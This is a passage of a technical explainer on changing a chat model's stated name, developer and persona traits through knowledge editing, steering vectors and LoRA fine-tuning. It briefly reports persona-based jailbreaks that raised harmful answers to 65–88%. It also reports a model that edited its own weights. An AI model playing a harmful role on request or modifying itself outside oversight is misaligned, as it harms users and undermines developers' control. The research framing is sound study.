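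Success was much lower on facts about characters in long conversations. Before editing, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct scored 11.3 out of 100 for matching the correct answer. It scored 15.9 with MEMIT-Merge and 21.9 with RoSE.

### Later edits that damage earlier ones

A developer might change the model's name in one update and its stated maker in another. If the two ROME edits share a key, the second makes the matrix return exactly the new value for that key. The search for that value does not protect the earlier answer, which survives only if the new value happens to preserve it.

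*Related Knowledge Perturbation Matters* tested sequences of edits made with ROME, MEMIT and a variant called PMET. The first edit scored much lower when the last edit concerned the same subject than when it concerned a different one. This effect appeared in GPT-2 XL, GPT-J and LLaMA-2, and the experiment was repeated 30 times per configuration with different facts. Fine-tuning and two other methods were much less sensitive to shared subjects, but they were also less effective overall.

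CounterFact could hardly have revealed this, because it averages 1.1 facts per subject. The researchers therefore built S2RKE, which has 22,064 facts about 4,503 people, organisations, places, works and other named entities. Liu and colleagues survey the field in *Rethinking Sequential Locate-Then-Edit* and still list interference between facts about one subject as an open problem.

Merging does not solve the problem for successive updates, because RoSE has to edit all the facts about a subject together. A developer who later changed only the model's name would also need to include its maker and its limits in the new edit.

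## Editing a model's name and developer

Changing the developer at the model's name, and leaving "I" alone, might avoid the trouble with the pronoun. "ChatGPT" refers to the same product whoever uses the word, and recent training text describes such products much as it describes the Space Needle. Whether the edit helps depends on how the model gets from "I" to its name, and from its name to a company.

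### Three statements

Take an invented assistant called Veldra, made by Orrin Labs. Another company, Castell, has taken over its development and wants the model to name Castell as its maker. Three statements matter here:

- "Veldra was made by Orrin Labs" describes a named product.
- "I am Veldra" identifies the speaker with that product.
- "I was made by Orrin Labs" describes the speaker.

The statement about the product is an ordinary triple, (Veldra, made by, Orrin Labs). ROME can edit it at the last token of "Veldra", just as it can change a tower's location to Paris in the model.

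"I am Veldra" becomes (I, am, Veldra), with the name as the object. Changing the name the model gives would therefore require an edit at "I", with the new name as the target. An edit at "Veldra" cannot do this, because that token does not exist yet when the model predicts what follows "I am". Reversing the sentence to "Veldra is me" doesn't help either. The name becomes the subject, but the object is now a pronoun, and the sentence is false if the user says it.

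"I was made by Orrin Labs" is harder to classify, because a model could produce it in two ways. It might retrieve its name, Veldra, and then retrieve Veldra's maker. Or it might have learned from many such replies in post-training to answer questions about its maker with "Orrin Labs", without using its own name. In that case, an edit at "Veldra" would leave the reply unchanged.

Even if the model uses its name to find the answer, the edit may come too early. Each position passes through the edited layer only once. If "Veldra" is not in the conversation, the model has to build a vector resembling Veldra's key at some other position before that layer. If it works out its name only in later layers, the computation at that position has already passed the edited matrix. A system prompt that begins "You are Veldra" avoids this because the name is in the text, and attention can carry the edited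 value forward from it.

Cohen, Biran and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models*, ran a test with a similar structure. For example, after editing the siblings of the musician Prince, they asked about the siblings of the founder of Paisley Park Records. The question refers to Prince without naming him, much as "I" refers to Veldra. GPT-2 XL answered 37.7% of such questions correctly after ROME's edits and 39.1% after MEMIT's. The researchers counted only edits that had worked on the original fact, and only questions that the model could answer before the edit. These figures are at best a rough guide to chat models, because a chat model has probably had much more training in linking "I" with its name than GPT-2 XL had in linking Prince with his record label.

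### A grid of predictions

Suppose we edit one copy of the model at "Veldra", using the sentence "Veldra was made by", and another copy at "I", using "I was made by" and a key taken from the assistant's own turns. No one appears to have published a test of ROME, MEMIT or AlphaEdit on a model's own name or developer, so every entry below is a prediction from the mechanism.

| Prompt | After an edit at "Veldra" | After an edit at "I" |
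|---|---|---|
| "Veldra was made by" | Castell | Orrin Labs |
| "Who made you?", no name in the conversation | Orrin Labs, unless the reply gives the name first | Castell in a full sentence, Orrin Labs in a bare answer |
| The assistant's reply starts "I was made by" | Orrin Labs | Castell |
| "Who made you?", after the system prompt "You are Veldra" | Often Castell | Castell in a full sentence |
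| "Who made you?", after the system prompt "You are Tamsin" | Orrin Labs, or a guess | Castell in a full sentence |
| The same statements in German | Castell for "Veldra wurde entwickelt von", less reliably | Orrin Labs for "Ich wurde entwickelt von" |

The second row implies that the effect of an edit at the name depends on word order. The edit can change the developer given after "I'm Veldra, an assistant made by", but not the one in "I was made by Orrin Labs, and my name is Veldra", where the developer comes before the name. A model with this edit might therefore give different developers in two replies to the same question. Testing this would be an easy first experiment, since it needs only one edit and a few dozen sampled answers.

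Real system prompts complicate the fourth row, because they often name the developer as well. If the prompt still names Orrin Labs as the developer, the model can copy that name despite the edit. If someone updates the prompt to name Castell, the model can copy the new name, so the edit is mostly unnecessary.

Tamsin stands for a product that another business builds on Veldra. The model has no stored fact about Tamsin's maker, and the edited name never appears in the conversation, so an edit at "Veldra" has nothing to act on. An edit at "I" should carry over better if the model's internal state under an assigned name stays close to its usual one. Danilov, Nourbakhsh and colleagues (2026) give some reason to expect that it does in *Many Are My Names*. They used sparse autoencoders, which break a model's internal vectors into more interpretable components called features, to examine Gemma-3-4B-IT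 at the tokens "I" and "you" and at the tokens between turns. The model answered as itself, as one of four assigned characters (a janitor, a teacher, a factory robot and a dog), or as the author of a story.

Of the features that survived filtering at layer 17, the assistant shared 44 with the assigned characters but only 7 with the stories. Strengthening certain features at layer 9 could also bring the assistant back after a character had replied. An assigned character therefore seems more like a modified assistant than a separate speaker. If the same holds for editing keys, an edit at the assistant's "I" would also affect Tamsin but might affect characters in stories less. However, Danilov and colleagues measured the residual stream, not the keys, and chose emotional messages to make differences between speakers easier to see.

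The last row depends on whether the tokens stay the same. German text usually keeps a product's name unchanged, but "Ich" is a different token from "I". An edit to "cheese" had no effect on "fromage", which suggests that editing a word does not automatically affect its translation. An edit at the name would probably also fail in a language that writes "Veldra" in another script.

An unedited model's account of itself can also depend on the language. *I'm Spartacus, No, I'm Spartacus* (Li, Zhuang and colleagues, 2024) collects reports of this. In one, Google's Bard said yes when asked in Chinese whether Baidu had developed it, and stuck to that answer when the person repeated the question in English. *Self-Cognition in Large Language Models* (Chen, Shi and colleagues, 2024) reports that Qwen models described an identity beyond "helpful assistant" when prompted in Chinese but not in English.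 The prompts invited such answers, so this may have been role-play. Anyone testing an edit should still record the unedited model's answers in every language first.

### A ROME-type edit at "I"

There is one published test of a ROME-type edit to first-person statements, although it changes personality instead of a name. In *Personality Editing for Language Models through Adjusting Self-Referential Queries*, Hwang, Kim and colleagues (2025) used r-ROME, Gupta and colleagues' corrected version of ROME, to try to give two chat models traits from the Myers-Briggs Type Indicator, a popular personality questionnaire. Each edit consisted of a question and the start of an answer, such as "I usually feel more persuaded by", with "I" as the subject and "factual" as the target.

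They made twelve edits per trait and had the models reply to messages from a collection of emotional conversations. GPT-4o then rated how strongly each reply expressed the trait, on a scale from 0 to 1. These are the scores for "Thinking", the tendency to decide by logic instead of feeling:

| Model | Unedited | MEMIT | r-ROME | Prompt asking for the trait |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct | 0.365 | 0.450 | 0.620 | 0.305 |
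| Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3 | 0.381 | 0.399 | 0.444 | 0.585 |

In Qwen, editing worked best on the "Thinking" trait. Averaged over all eight traits, r-ROME raised the score by 0.115 in Qwen and 0.054 in Mistral, while MEMIT raised it by about 0.02 in both. The edits reduced the models' general abilities only slightly on the measures the researchers used.

So an edit at "I" can change what a chat model writes. This is consistent with the argument about prefix averaging, because Hwang and colleagues took the key from "I" in the context of each prompt, after a question and a label marking the answer. Their method is close to the remedy of using the assistant's own turns. The preceding questions may also have kept the edits from interfering with each other. When the researchers edited Qwen for "Introversion" and "Thinking" together, it scored 0.665 and 0.652, slightly better than with separate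 edits.

They did not test whether the edit was confined to the assistant, and one of their examples raises doubts. A user writes "I had a good day at work" and mentions watching TV. The model edited for "Thinking" replies that this is an interesting perspective and asks what the user likes to watch, without using "I" or "me". If the edit caused this change of tone, it must have acted through the user's "I" or through other tokens with similar keys. The difference in a single reply could be chance, but it is the kind of leak that would be expected from the overlap ratio. Scoring the edited model on messages with and without a first-person pronoun would show whether the user's pronouns trigger the edit.

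The test is also flawed for "I", because some of the published edits use "me" where "I" would be correct, and one for the opposite trait, "Feeling", has "facts" as its subject. The evidence therefore doesn't fully support the paper's claim to have edited the model's internal self-concept. Editing a developer's name also requires more accuracy than editing a trait, because making a model sound somewhat more logical is a partial success, while a model that names the right company 60% of the time is still unreliable.

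Others avoid pronouns altogether. In *PersonaEdit* (2026), a study of personalised editing, a language model extracts the subject from each question. Its instructions rule out "I", "you" and "my" and require a uniquely identifiable subject.

### How firmly a model is attached to its name

An edit to "I am Veldra" relies on a reasonably stable link in the weights between the speaker and a name. Several studies of unedited models suggest that this link is often weak, and that a model can give a name and a developer that don't match.

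The 2024 study by Li and colleagues put 77 identity questions to models from a collection of 27 and found confusion in seven. Wrong claims about the creator made up 63.13% of the cases, while wrong names were almost absent. This is what one would expect if a model had learned its name and its maker as separate replies. A model that inferred its maker from its correct name would also have to be wrong about who makes the product, which the study did not check. The shares may partly depend on question order, since each session ended at the first sign of confusion. The researchers think that developers had already fixed the well-publicised errors about names. All of these models are now old.

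Lehr, Cipperman and Banaji (2025), in *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models*, found by accident that the link between a model and its name can be weak. They gave models a list of pleasant and unpleasant words and asked them to write one of two names, such as "GPT" or "Gemini", next to each. On its public website, GPT-4o matched the pleasant words with its own name and the unpleasant ones with its rival's in 98.4% of cases against Gemini and 90.1% against Claude. Through the API, the interface for programmers, the figures were 52.7% and 51.3%, no better than chance.

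The researchers suspected that the API version lacked the system prompt that identifies the model. When they asked the leading question "Which version of Claude are you?", both GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash replied that they were Claude 2.0. In a better-controlled experiment, the researchers then added one line to the system prompt, identifying the model either correctly or as its rival, and ran 240 queries per condition. The table shows how often the answers favoured the model's true name or company.

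| Comparison | Told its true identity | Told it is the rival |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o: GPT over Gemini | 94.3% | 0.2% |
| GPT-4o: GPT over Claude | 91.2% | 0.4% |
| GPT-4o: OpenAI over Google | 97.9% | 10.0% |
| GPT-4o: OpenAI over Anthropic | 90.7% | 7.9% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash: Gemini over GPT | 98.9% | 55.6% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash: Gemini over Claude | 89.5% | 11.8% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash: Google over OpenAI | 85.2% | 44.0% |
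| Gemini 2.0 Flash: Google over Anthropic | 74.0% | 13.3% |

One line of text completely reversed GPT-4o's preferences. Gemini's preferences reversed in comparisons with Claude but only weakened in comparisons with GPT, so its weights may still encode something about its own identity.

The figures for companies resemble the step from "I am N" to "I was made by D". A model told that it was Gemini also came to favour Google. It may have used stored knowledge about who makes Gemini, but the prompt can also supply the link between a product and its maker. When Lehr and colleagues told the models that they were Kingo, a fictitious product, the models favoured its fictitious maker, Ramp AI. That link could only have come from the prompt.

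Lehr and colleagues argue that this is more than role-play, because instructions to be neutral barely reduced the effect. That does not settle the question, since a model can play a character while trying to be neutral. Whether it was role-play matters little for editing, because the word "I" took on whichever name the context supplied either way. One sentence in a system prompt could therefore override an edit that stores a new name at "I". Developers may well want this, since businesses often choose their own name for an assistant.

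Newer models vary a great deal. *STEMMA* (Krishna and Jain, 2026) tested 16 of them with 12 indirect prompts, which hid the question about identity in a story, an image or an unrelated request. Each prompt started 10 conversations, and models that could not read images received only the nine text prompts. If a model evaded the question, another model asked up to three increasingly direct follow-ups. Gemini 3.1 Pro then classified the whole conversation.

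MiniMax-M2.5 plainly claimed in the first person to be another developer's model in 82% of its conversations, or 96% counting hedged and fictional claims. Qwen3.5-Plus made plain claims of this kind in 74% and Step-3.5-Flash in 66%. GPT-5.4-Nano, Grok-4.1-fast and Llama-3.3-70B hardly ever did. Models that got it wrong mostly named Anthropic, OpenAI or Google as their developer.

These rates don't describe ordinary use, because Krishna and Jain expected the models to do well on direct questions and deliberately chose harder prompts. No human labelled the conversations, and a partial manual check found that the judge sometimes confused plain claims with hedged ones. The prompts would still make a demanding test for an edit. An edited model could answer "Castell" every time it is asked "Who made you?" but answer "Orrin Labs" when the question is part of a story.

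The rate of plain false claims fell sharply in later versions of the same model families, from 61% in Kimi-K2.5 to 11% in K2.6 and from 74% in Qwen3.5-Plus to 14% in 3.6-Plus. The cause is unknown, but better training on identity is plausible. Fine-tuning on self-descriptions is also the usual way to give a model a new name.

### Names that already mean something else

Veldra is a convenient example because nothing else has that name. Llama is also an animal, Gemini is a constellation and a series of NASA spacecraft, and Claude is a man's name. For these models, even the statement about the product may be hard to edit cleanly.

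One averaged key for "Gemini" would cover the model, the constellation and the spacecraft, as with the two Michael Jordans. After an edit to "Gemini was developed by", a question about who built the Gemini spacecraft might produce the new AI company's name. The risk is smaller for the constellation, because hardly anyone asks who developed it. "Llama" may be easier to distinguish from the animal mid-sentence, where the animal's name is usually lowercase and therefore has different tokens, but the two look the same at the start of a sentence.

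ROME's penalty against essence drift could preserve the wrong meaning of "Gemini", because without further context the model may well continue "Gemini is a" with "constellation". Prefixes taken from articles about AI would help with both the key and the penalty, but the edit might then fail on questions asked without such context. These points are all inferences.

Version numbers cause a smaller problem. "Gemini" and "Gemini 3.8 Flash" end in different tokens, so an edit made at the last token of one name may not affect the other. An edit that did affect both might also change the developer given for every other model in the family. The test set should therefore include the bare name, the full name, other models in the family and older meanings of "Gemini".

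### What else a new developer should change

If Castell now makes Veldra, other answers should change too, such as which country Veldra's maker is in. Cohen and colleagues call these consequences ripple effects, and their benchmark, RippleEdits, tests for them with facts from Wikidata. The table applies five of its six tests to Veldra, alongside ROME's accuracy on the benchmark's own facts in GPT-2 XL. (The sixth checks that adding one item to a list, such as a second developer, leaves the others in place.)

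| What the test checks | Example for Veldra | ROME's accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Facts about the new object | Who heads the company that made Veldra? | 37.9% |
| The subject under a description | Who made you? | 37.7% |
| Logical consequences | Which assistants does Castell make? | 26.5% |
| Facts that should stay the same | When did Veldra come out? | 37.6% |
| Other names for the subject | Who made Veldra Chat? | At least 86.8% |

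The last figure is the lowest across all models and methods in the study. It is well above the 61% that Yan and colleagues measured for rephrased subjects, so results on alternative names evidently depend on the test.

Models handled the logical consequences of an edit less well when the subject was well known. After ROME edits, GPT-J got 53.8% of these consequences right for randomly chosen subjects but only 5.5% for popular ones, perhaps because more facts depend on each popular subject. A famous assistant would count as a popular subject. In a sample of 200 ROME failures in the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA, the model kept its old answer in 20.5%, declined to answer in 45% and gave another wrong or irrelevant answer in the rest. An edited assistant might therefore name Castell as its maker and then invent the name of Castell's chief executive.

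These results are from 2023, and the models are now very old. ROME did better in the larger models, but putting the new fact in the prompt worked better still, by an average of 29 percentage points in LLaMA. Prompting is the obvious alternative for an assistant that already runs with a system prompt, and it covers "Who made you?" directly because the prompt can refer to the model as "you".

Wikidata-style facts don't cover some consequences of a new developer, such as where to find the documentation, which terms of use apply and whom to contact about a bill. Li and colleagues asked 208 people which errors about identity would put them off using a model. Links or references belonging to another company's service had the largest effect, reducing the number of tasks for which people would still use the model by 40.6%. An edit that changes the company's name but leaves the old support address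 in place would produce this error.

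## Why persona traits do not fit the triple format

The question of who developed a model has a correct answer, but "the assistant is patient" describes how a model behaves over many conversations. Written as a triple, that description becomes (the assistant, is, patient). ROME would compute the key at "assistant" and search for a value that makes "patient" the likely next word after "The assistant is".

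That search rewards only producing the word "patient", and a model can call itself patient while giving short-tempered replies. The trait also has to show in conversations that mention neither the assistant nor patience. Suppose a user asks for the fourth time how a mortgage works and adds that the last explanation was useless. A patient reply would start again with a simpler example, probably without mentioning either.

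Many chat templates put the word "assistant" in the tag before each reply. But the word's key there may differ from its key in ordinary prose, and even if the two matched exactly, the edited layer would only return a value that ROME selected for its effect on one adjective. This is an inference from the mechanism.

The usual way of scoring an edit doesn't suit persona traits either. A tower can't be in both Seattle and Paris, so an editor can check whether the new city has become more probable than the old one. But an assistant can be patient, curious and careful at once, so there is no particular old word to compare with "patient".

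### Three kinds of persona statement

A triple suits some statements about a persona better than others.

| Kind of statement | Example | Can a triple express it? |
|---|---|---|
| Stated attribute | The assistant describes itself as patient | Yes: (the assistant, describes itself as, patient) |
| Opinion on a topic | The assistant finds chess tedious | Partly: "chess" can be the subject, but the triple then omits who holds the opinion |
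| Behavioural disposition | The assistant explains again, without irritation, when a user is confused | No |

A disposition is closer to a rule than to a fact:

$$\text{disposition}: \text{situations} \rightarrow \text{replies}$$

It has the same form as Kaplan's character for "I", which maps contexts to contents. A triple has room for only one output.

The traits a model says it has can differ from how it tends to behave. *The Personality Illusion* (Han, Kocielnik and colleagues, 2025) found this in 12 chat models, using questionnaires for self-description and separate tasks for behaviour. To measure sycophancy, for example, the study had a model answer a moral dilemma, showed it the same dilemma with a contrary opinion from the user, and recorded whether it changed its answer. Prompting the models to be agreeable strongly raised the agreeableness they reported (a regression coefficient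 of 3.95), but the coefficient for sycophancy was 0.03, indistinguishable from zero.

An agreeable person need not give way on a moral dilemma, so that result may partly reflect the choice of task. But the mismatch was widespread. Without persona prompts, only about 24% of the associations between reported traits and tasks were significant, and 52% of those matched the direction found in human studies, compared with the 50% expected by chance. The largest Qwen model did better, with 82% agreement in direction. These experiments used prompts rather than edits, but they show that a changed self-description is poor evidence of changed behaviour.

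### Editing opinions in 2023

*Editing Personality For Large Language Models* (Mao, Wang and colleagues, 2023) introduced the first benchmark for editing personality, which dealt with opinions. Each target paired a topic with a trait, such as neuroticism about the band Coldplay. GPT-4 wrote opinions on 2,000 topics that expressed neuroticism, extraversion or agreeableness, averaging about 42 tokens each. A successful edit changes the model's answer to "What do you think of Coldplay?" and leaves its opinions on other topics alone, so an edit that made the model neurotic in general would lose points.

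The tests covered four methods. MEND trains a separate network to turn a fine-tuning gradient into a weight update. SERAC keeps the original weights and sends relevant questions through a small additional model. IKE puts worked examples in the prompt. The fourth and simplest method only describes the trait in the prompt.

In the table, "edit success" is a score based on the probability the edited model assigns to the prewritten opinions. The last column uses a classifier to test whether the opinions the model generated show the target trait. Random guessing among three traits would give about 33%.

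| Model and method | Edit success | Own opinions with the target trait |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-J, MEND | 55.5 | 35.5% |
| GPT-J, SERAC | 64.1 | No fluent text |
| GPT-J, prompt | 38.4 | 34.5% |
| GPT-J, IKE | 47.4 | 39.3% |
| Llama-2-7B-chat, MEND | 48.6 | 29.8% |
| Llama-2-7B-chat, SERAC | 51.7 | No fluent text |
| Llama-2-7B-chat, prompt | 35.3 | 68.5% |
| Llama-2-7B-chat, IKE | 45.8 | 72.0% |

On Llama, MEND and SERAC had the highest edit success because they raised the probability of the target text more than the other methods did, but they did worst when the model had to write its own opinions. SERAC could not produce fluent opinions, and MEND's were at about chance level even after incoherent ones were removed. These models are now very old, but a test based on the probability of a target string can still miss a complete failure in what the model writes.

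Mao and colleagues cite ROME and MEMIT but did not run them, and they give no reason. They could have used the triple format, because each topic supplies a subject. However, a 42-token opinion is much longer than the short object in a triple, and ROME loses much of the content of long answers. An edit at "Coldplay" would probably also affect every character the model writes who discusses the band, including a cheerful fan in a story.

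Later work on the same benchmark did not use a subject. *Probing then Editing Response Personality of Large Language Models* (2025) trained classifiers on the internal vectors of 11 open-weight models, then used the classifiers to shift those vectors as a model generated each token. The new personality appeared even when a system prompt told the model to keep its original one.

### Traits as directions

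If a trait affects every reply, one would expect to find some trace of it at most tokens. Researchers look for it as a direction in the residual stream, called a persona vector, and the usual way to find one is to subtract averages. Sun and Zhang (2026), in *Persona Vectors in Games*, did this for altruism in Qwen2.5-7B:

1. They had another model write 50 moral dilemmas.
2. They put each dilemma to Qwen with five prompts that encouraged altruism and five that discouraged it.
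3. They recorded the vectors at each layer and averaged them over the tokens of each reply.
4. A judge model rated every reply for altruism from 0 to 100. They kept the pairs in which the altruistic reply scored at least 50 and the other scored less.
5. They took the mean difference over the remaining pairs $S$:

$$x^{(\ell)}=\frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{i\in S}\left(P_i^{(\ell)}-N_i^{(\ell)}\right)$$

Here $P_i^{(\ell)}$ and $N_i^{(\ell)}$ are the averaged vectors of the altruistic and the non-altruistic reply at layer $\ell$. Subtraction removes what the two replies share, such as the topic, and averaging across pairs cancels differences that vary from pair to pair. For example, if the subtraction gives (2, 1) for one pair and (4, −1) for another, the persona vector is their average, (3, 0).

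Steering adds a multiple of this vector, $\beta x$, while the model generates text. In a game where the model had 100 dollars and could give any amount to another player, it gave 15 dollars on average without steering and up to 55 with $\beta = 3$. Steering in the opposite direction had weaker effects, and in two games strong negative steering made the model offer more, so selfishness may not simply be the reverse of the altruism direction.

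A steered model's words and actions can disagree. With a forgiveness vector, the model's replies in a game about trust sounded more forgiving as $\beta$ rose, but it sent less money to the player who had betrayed it. It wrote about rebuilding confidence with small, cautious amounts. So the gap between describing a trait and acting on it can occur with steering as well as with triples. The study covers one small model, and the judge that rated the games had also selected the replies used to build the vector.

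Sun and Zhang also built a vector for how altruistic the model predicts others will be. It changed predictions about the other player more than the original altruism vector did. So the model seems to represent its own altruism and other people's somewhat differently, which would make it easier to change only the assistant's altruism.

A persona can also affect many judgements at once. *Where is the Mind?* (Beckmann and Butlin, 2026) reviews work by Gilg and others on a direction that tracks how much a model likes a task. This direction is strongly active for creative writing when the model is the default assistant, and for writing phishing emails when the model plays an evil character. Reproducing such a change with triples would take a separate edit for every task.

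### The Assistant Axis

Lu and colleagues used the same kind of averaging to map whole characters in Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B. For each of 275 roles, including a gamer, an oracle and a ghost, they wrote five system prompts and paired each prompt with 240 questions, which gave 1,200 answers per role. A judge model rated how fully each answer was in character, and they discarded answers that did not take on the role. They then averaged the middle-layer vectors over the remaining answers, separately for full and partial role-play, which produced between 377 and 463 role vectors per model.

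The Assistant Axis is the difference between the model's default state and the average fully played role:

$$v=\bar h_{\text{default}}-\frac{1}{|R|}\sum_{r\in R}h_r$$

$R$ is the set of fully played roles and $h_r$ is the vector for role $r$. This axis is close to the direction in which the roles vary most, with a cosine similarity above 0.71 at the middle layer (1 means the same direction and 0 means a right angle). Consultants and reviewers are at one end, and bards and ghosts are at the other. Depending on the model, 4 to 19 directions account for 70% of the variation among roles.

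When Lu and colleagues repeated the procedure with 240 traits, "patient" was among the five trait vectors most similar to Llama's default state. Gemma's five included "calm" and "methodical" instead. On this view, patience is a matter of degree and overlaps with other traits, so it has no single value that an editor could replace.

#### Steering along the axis

Lu and colleagues then added multiples of the axis at every token. They tested this on persona-based jailbreaks, prompts that tell a model to play a character willing to give harmful answers. Without steering, these prompts produced harmful answers in 65.3% to 88.5% of cases, depending on the model, compared with 0.5% to 4.5% for the same questions asked directly. Steering towards the assistant significantly reduced the rate, often because the model gave a harmless answer to the question.

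Steering the models away from the assistant persona made them take on assigned roles more completely. When Qwen was told to be a debugger and asked its name, it normally replied that it was Qwen, developed by Tongyi Lab. With steering, it introduced itself as Alex Carter, a software developer with more than ten years of experience. Steering along one direction can therefore change the name and origin a model gives without editing either fact.

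They also tried a gentler intervention, activation capping, which acts only when the model moves too far from the assistant:

$$h \leftarrow h - v\cdot\min(\langle h,v\rangle-\tau,\;0)$$

Here $v$ has length 1, $\langle h,v\rangle$ is the position of the current vector $h$ along the axis, and $\tau$ is the lowest position allowed. If $\tau$ is 5, a position of 3 becomes 5 and a position of 7 stays the same. Lu and colleagues capped 8 of Qwen's 64 layers and 16 of Llama's 80, which cut harmful responses by nearly 60% without reducing performance on four benchmarks. They chose the layers and the threshold using these same evaluations, so the result may somewhat overstate how well capping works.

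The model's position also depends on the conversation. In simulated chats, the models stayed close to the assistant while helping with code but drifted away in therapy-like conversations and discussions of their own nature. The content of the user's latest message explained 53% to 77% of the variation in the next reply's position. Such variation is expected of a disposition, and it means a trait measured in one setting may not hold in another.

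### Other languages and other personas

*The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space* (Yoo, Rozen and Harris, 2026) extracted the axis from Qwen3-32B in 31 languages, using 30 roles and 50 questions. The axes from two English runs had a cosine similarity of 0.97. For the other languages, similarity to the English axis averaged 0.74 and ranged from 0.38 for Swahili to 0.91 for Spanish. Noise is unlikely to explain Swahili's low figure, because two Swahili runs had a similarity of 0.89. Languages with more text on the web generally had axes closer to the English one. Chinese was an exception at 0.62, even though Qwen comes from a Chinese company. GPT-5.6 Sol translated all the prompts, and nobody checked the translations.

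The difference in behaviour was much smaller. When the researchers steered away from the assistant in nine languages, using each language's own axis led to harmful help only 2.1 percentage points more often than using the English axis. A trait change along the English direction would therefore probably carry over usefully to most languages. But capping at the English threshold $\tau$ would alter ordinary replies in all 30 other languages, because their default states fell below it.

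The assistant also seems to serve as a reference point for other characters. In *The Assistant as a Privileged Persona*, G. (2026) had Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct write one-sentence summaries of 30 news articles under 22 personas. G. then asked the model, under each persona and as the plain assistant, whether it had written the summaries. As the assistant, it claimed the librarian's summaries as its own with a probability of 0.89, compared with 0.05 for the pirate's. The further a persona's vector was from the assistant's, the less often the assistant claimed its text (correlation −0.88).

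Distance did not work nearly as well when another persona was the judge. For distinctive characters such as the pirate, the best predictor compared two levels of uncertainty:

$$\Delta H_A=H_{\text{Asst}}(\text{text})-H_e(\text{text})$$

$H$ is the model's average uncertainty about the next token as it reads the text, either as the assistant or as the judging persona $e$. The pirate tended to claim a summary if the model was less uncertain reading it as the pirate than as the assistant. G. also tried 22 other personas as the reference in place of the assistant. The assistant was still among the best three references for seven of the eight most distinctive judges, but it did poorly for personas that resembled it.

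These are correlations in one model, so they don't prove that the model makes this comparison. If it does, a change to the assistant's character could also affect how other personas recognise their own text, a side effect that the usual specificity tests would miss.

### Writing a direction into the weights

Steering lasts only as long as someone applies it, but a low-rank change to the weights could make a trait direction permanent. This is a reasonable objection to the claim that traits are out of reach for weight editing. ROME's own update is a rank-one matrix, and every such matrix has the form $ua^T$, so the edited layer returns

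$$W'k = Wk+(a^{T}k)\,u$$

The edit adds the vector $u$, scaled for each key $k$ by $a^Tk$, which in a ROME edit is the overlap ratio. The algebra allows $u$ to be a persona vector.

A trait edit needs a different $a$ from the one ROME computes. Suppose a model has only two keys, (2, 1) and (2, −1). For an edit at the first, ROME's formula gives $a = (0.25, 0.5)$, so the first key receives the whole change and the second receives none. A trait should affect both keys equally, which requires $a = (0.5, 0)$. This vector uses only the component the keys share, but ROME's weighting by $C^{-1}$ reduces that component relative to the one that distinguishes them. Replacing "patient" with a better target would not fix this, because the edit would still apply only at the subject.

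Beckmann and Butlin point out that LoRA's small added matrices can learn to add a constant vector. If that vector points along a persona direction, the training is equivalent to steering. But a low-rank matrix with no constant term can only approximate a constant vector, and it does so better when its inputs have more in common. Steering also works best in a narrow band of middle layers and has almost no effect in late ones.

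An editor can also weaken a direction without any training:

$$W'=(I-\alpha uu^{T})W$$

For a vector $u$ of length 1, this change removes a fraction $\alpha$ of the output's component along $u$ for every key. With $u = (1, 0)$ and $\alpha = 0.05$, an output of (4, 3) becomes (3.8, 3). *Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights* (2026) describes a 27-billion-parameter model that made such a change to itself. The model computed the mean difference between 20 answers that finished and 20 that ran out of tokens, then removed 5% of that direction from both output matrices of layer 8.

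In three tests of this edit, 4, 6 and 14 wrong answers became right, while 2, 5 and 4 right answers became wrong. The first two results are close to even, and the model had already tried other edits that made things worse, so selection may account for some of the gain. Still, finishing an answer in time is a behavioural disposition, and the edit needed neither a subject nor an object.

A direction written into the weights in this way would act on the user's text and on characters in stories as well as on the assistant, so an irritable villain might become more patient too. To prevent this, $a$ would have to respond to a signal of who is speaking, such as the self-index that Li and colleagues found in some models.

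This account may also explain how Hwang and colleagues changed a trait with edits at "I". Their formula includes $C$, but their published settings appear to switch off the weighting by $C^{-1}$, which would leave the shared part of the keys at full strength. If so, their edits may have worked partly as steering, because the changes for words such as "factual" and "numbers" would add up to a direction applied to many tokens. Four edits raised Qwen's score for "Thinking" to 0.515, achieving more than half of the gain from all twelve. Putting the same twelve questions and answers in the prompt instead gave a score of 0.430.

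One could test this explanation by measuring how much the edited layer's output changes at tokens other than "I" and "me". If the edit depends on the pronoun, those changes should be small. If it works like steering, they should be substantial and point in a similar direction across unrelated sentences.

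## Changing self-descriptions by training instead of by subject edits

Developers who want a chat model to identify itself by a new name and maker usually train it on example dialogues. ModelScope, a Chinese model-sharing platform, includes a recipe for this in its training toolkit, ms-swift.

### A ten-minute recipe

The toolkit includes a set of questions about identity, called self-cognition data, whose answers have slots for a name and a developer that the user fills in. The example in ModelScope's *Best Practices for Self-Cognition Fine-Tuning*, from June 2024, names the model Xiao Huang and gives ModelScope as its developer. Training on 500 of these dialogues mixed with 1,000 general ones, half in English and half in Chinese, took under seven and a half minutes. Before training, Qwen2-7B-Instruct replied that it had no personal name and suggested "Assistant". Afterwards, it introduced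 itself in both languages as Xiao Huang, developed by ModelScope.

The version in ModelScope's *Quick Start* uses the newer Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507 with the same mix of data. Training takes about ten minutes and 13 GB of memory on a single consumer graphics card.

Both versions use LoRA, which adds the product of two small trained matrices, $A$ and $B$, to each original matrix $W$:

$$W' = W+\frac{\alpha}{r}BA$$

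The newer recipe sets $r$ to 8 and $\alpha$ to 32, so the change to each layer's weight matrix has a rank of at most 8 and a scaling factor of 4. It changes every linear layer, including those in attention, whereas ROME makes a rank-one change to a single matrix.

The 2024 guide says that self-cognition training "involves knowledge editing" and therefore recommends adapting the MLPs, which ROME also edits. It adds that adapting all linear layers usually works best, but gives no figures. Adapting attention as well may help because the model uses it to carry information about the speaker from the template's tokens, or just because there are more trainable weights.

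One of the guide's sample answers shows a possible side effect. Asked "What's delicious here?", the original model listed ten Chinese dishes. The trained model began by saying that, as an AI language model, it could not taste food, and then named three dishes. This is only one answer, and the model may have learned that opening from the general dialogues. Still, a test of whether the model knows its name would miss this kind of change because it would not include a question about food.

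### Why training needs no subject token

Dialogue training adjusts the weights to make the example answers more probable. The loss for one dialogue is

$$L=-\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log p(y_t\mid c,y_1,\ldots,y_{t-1})$$

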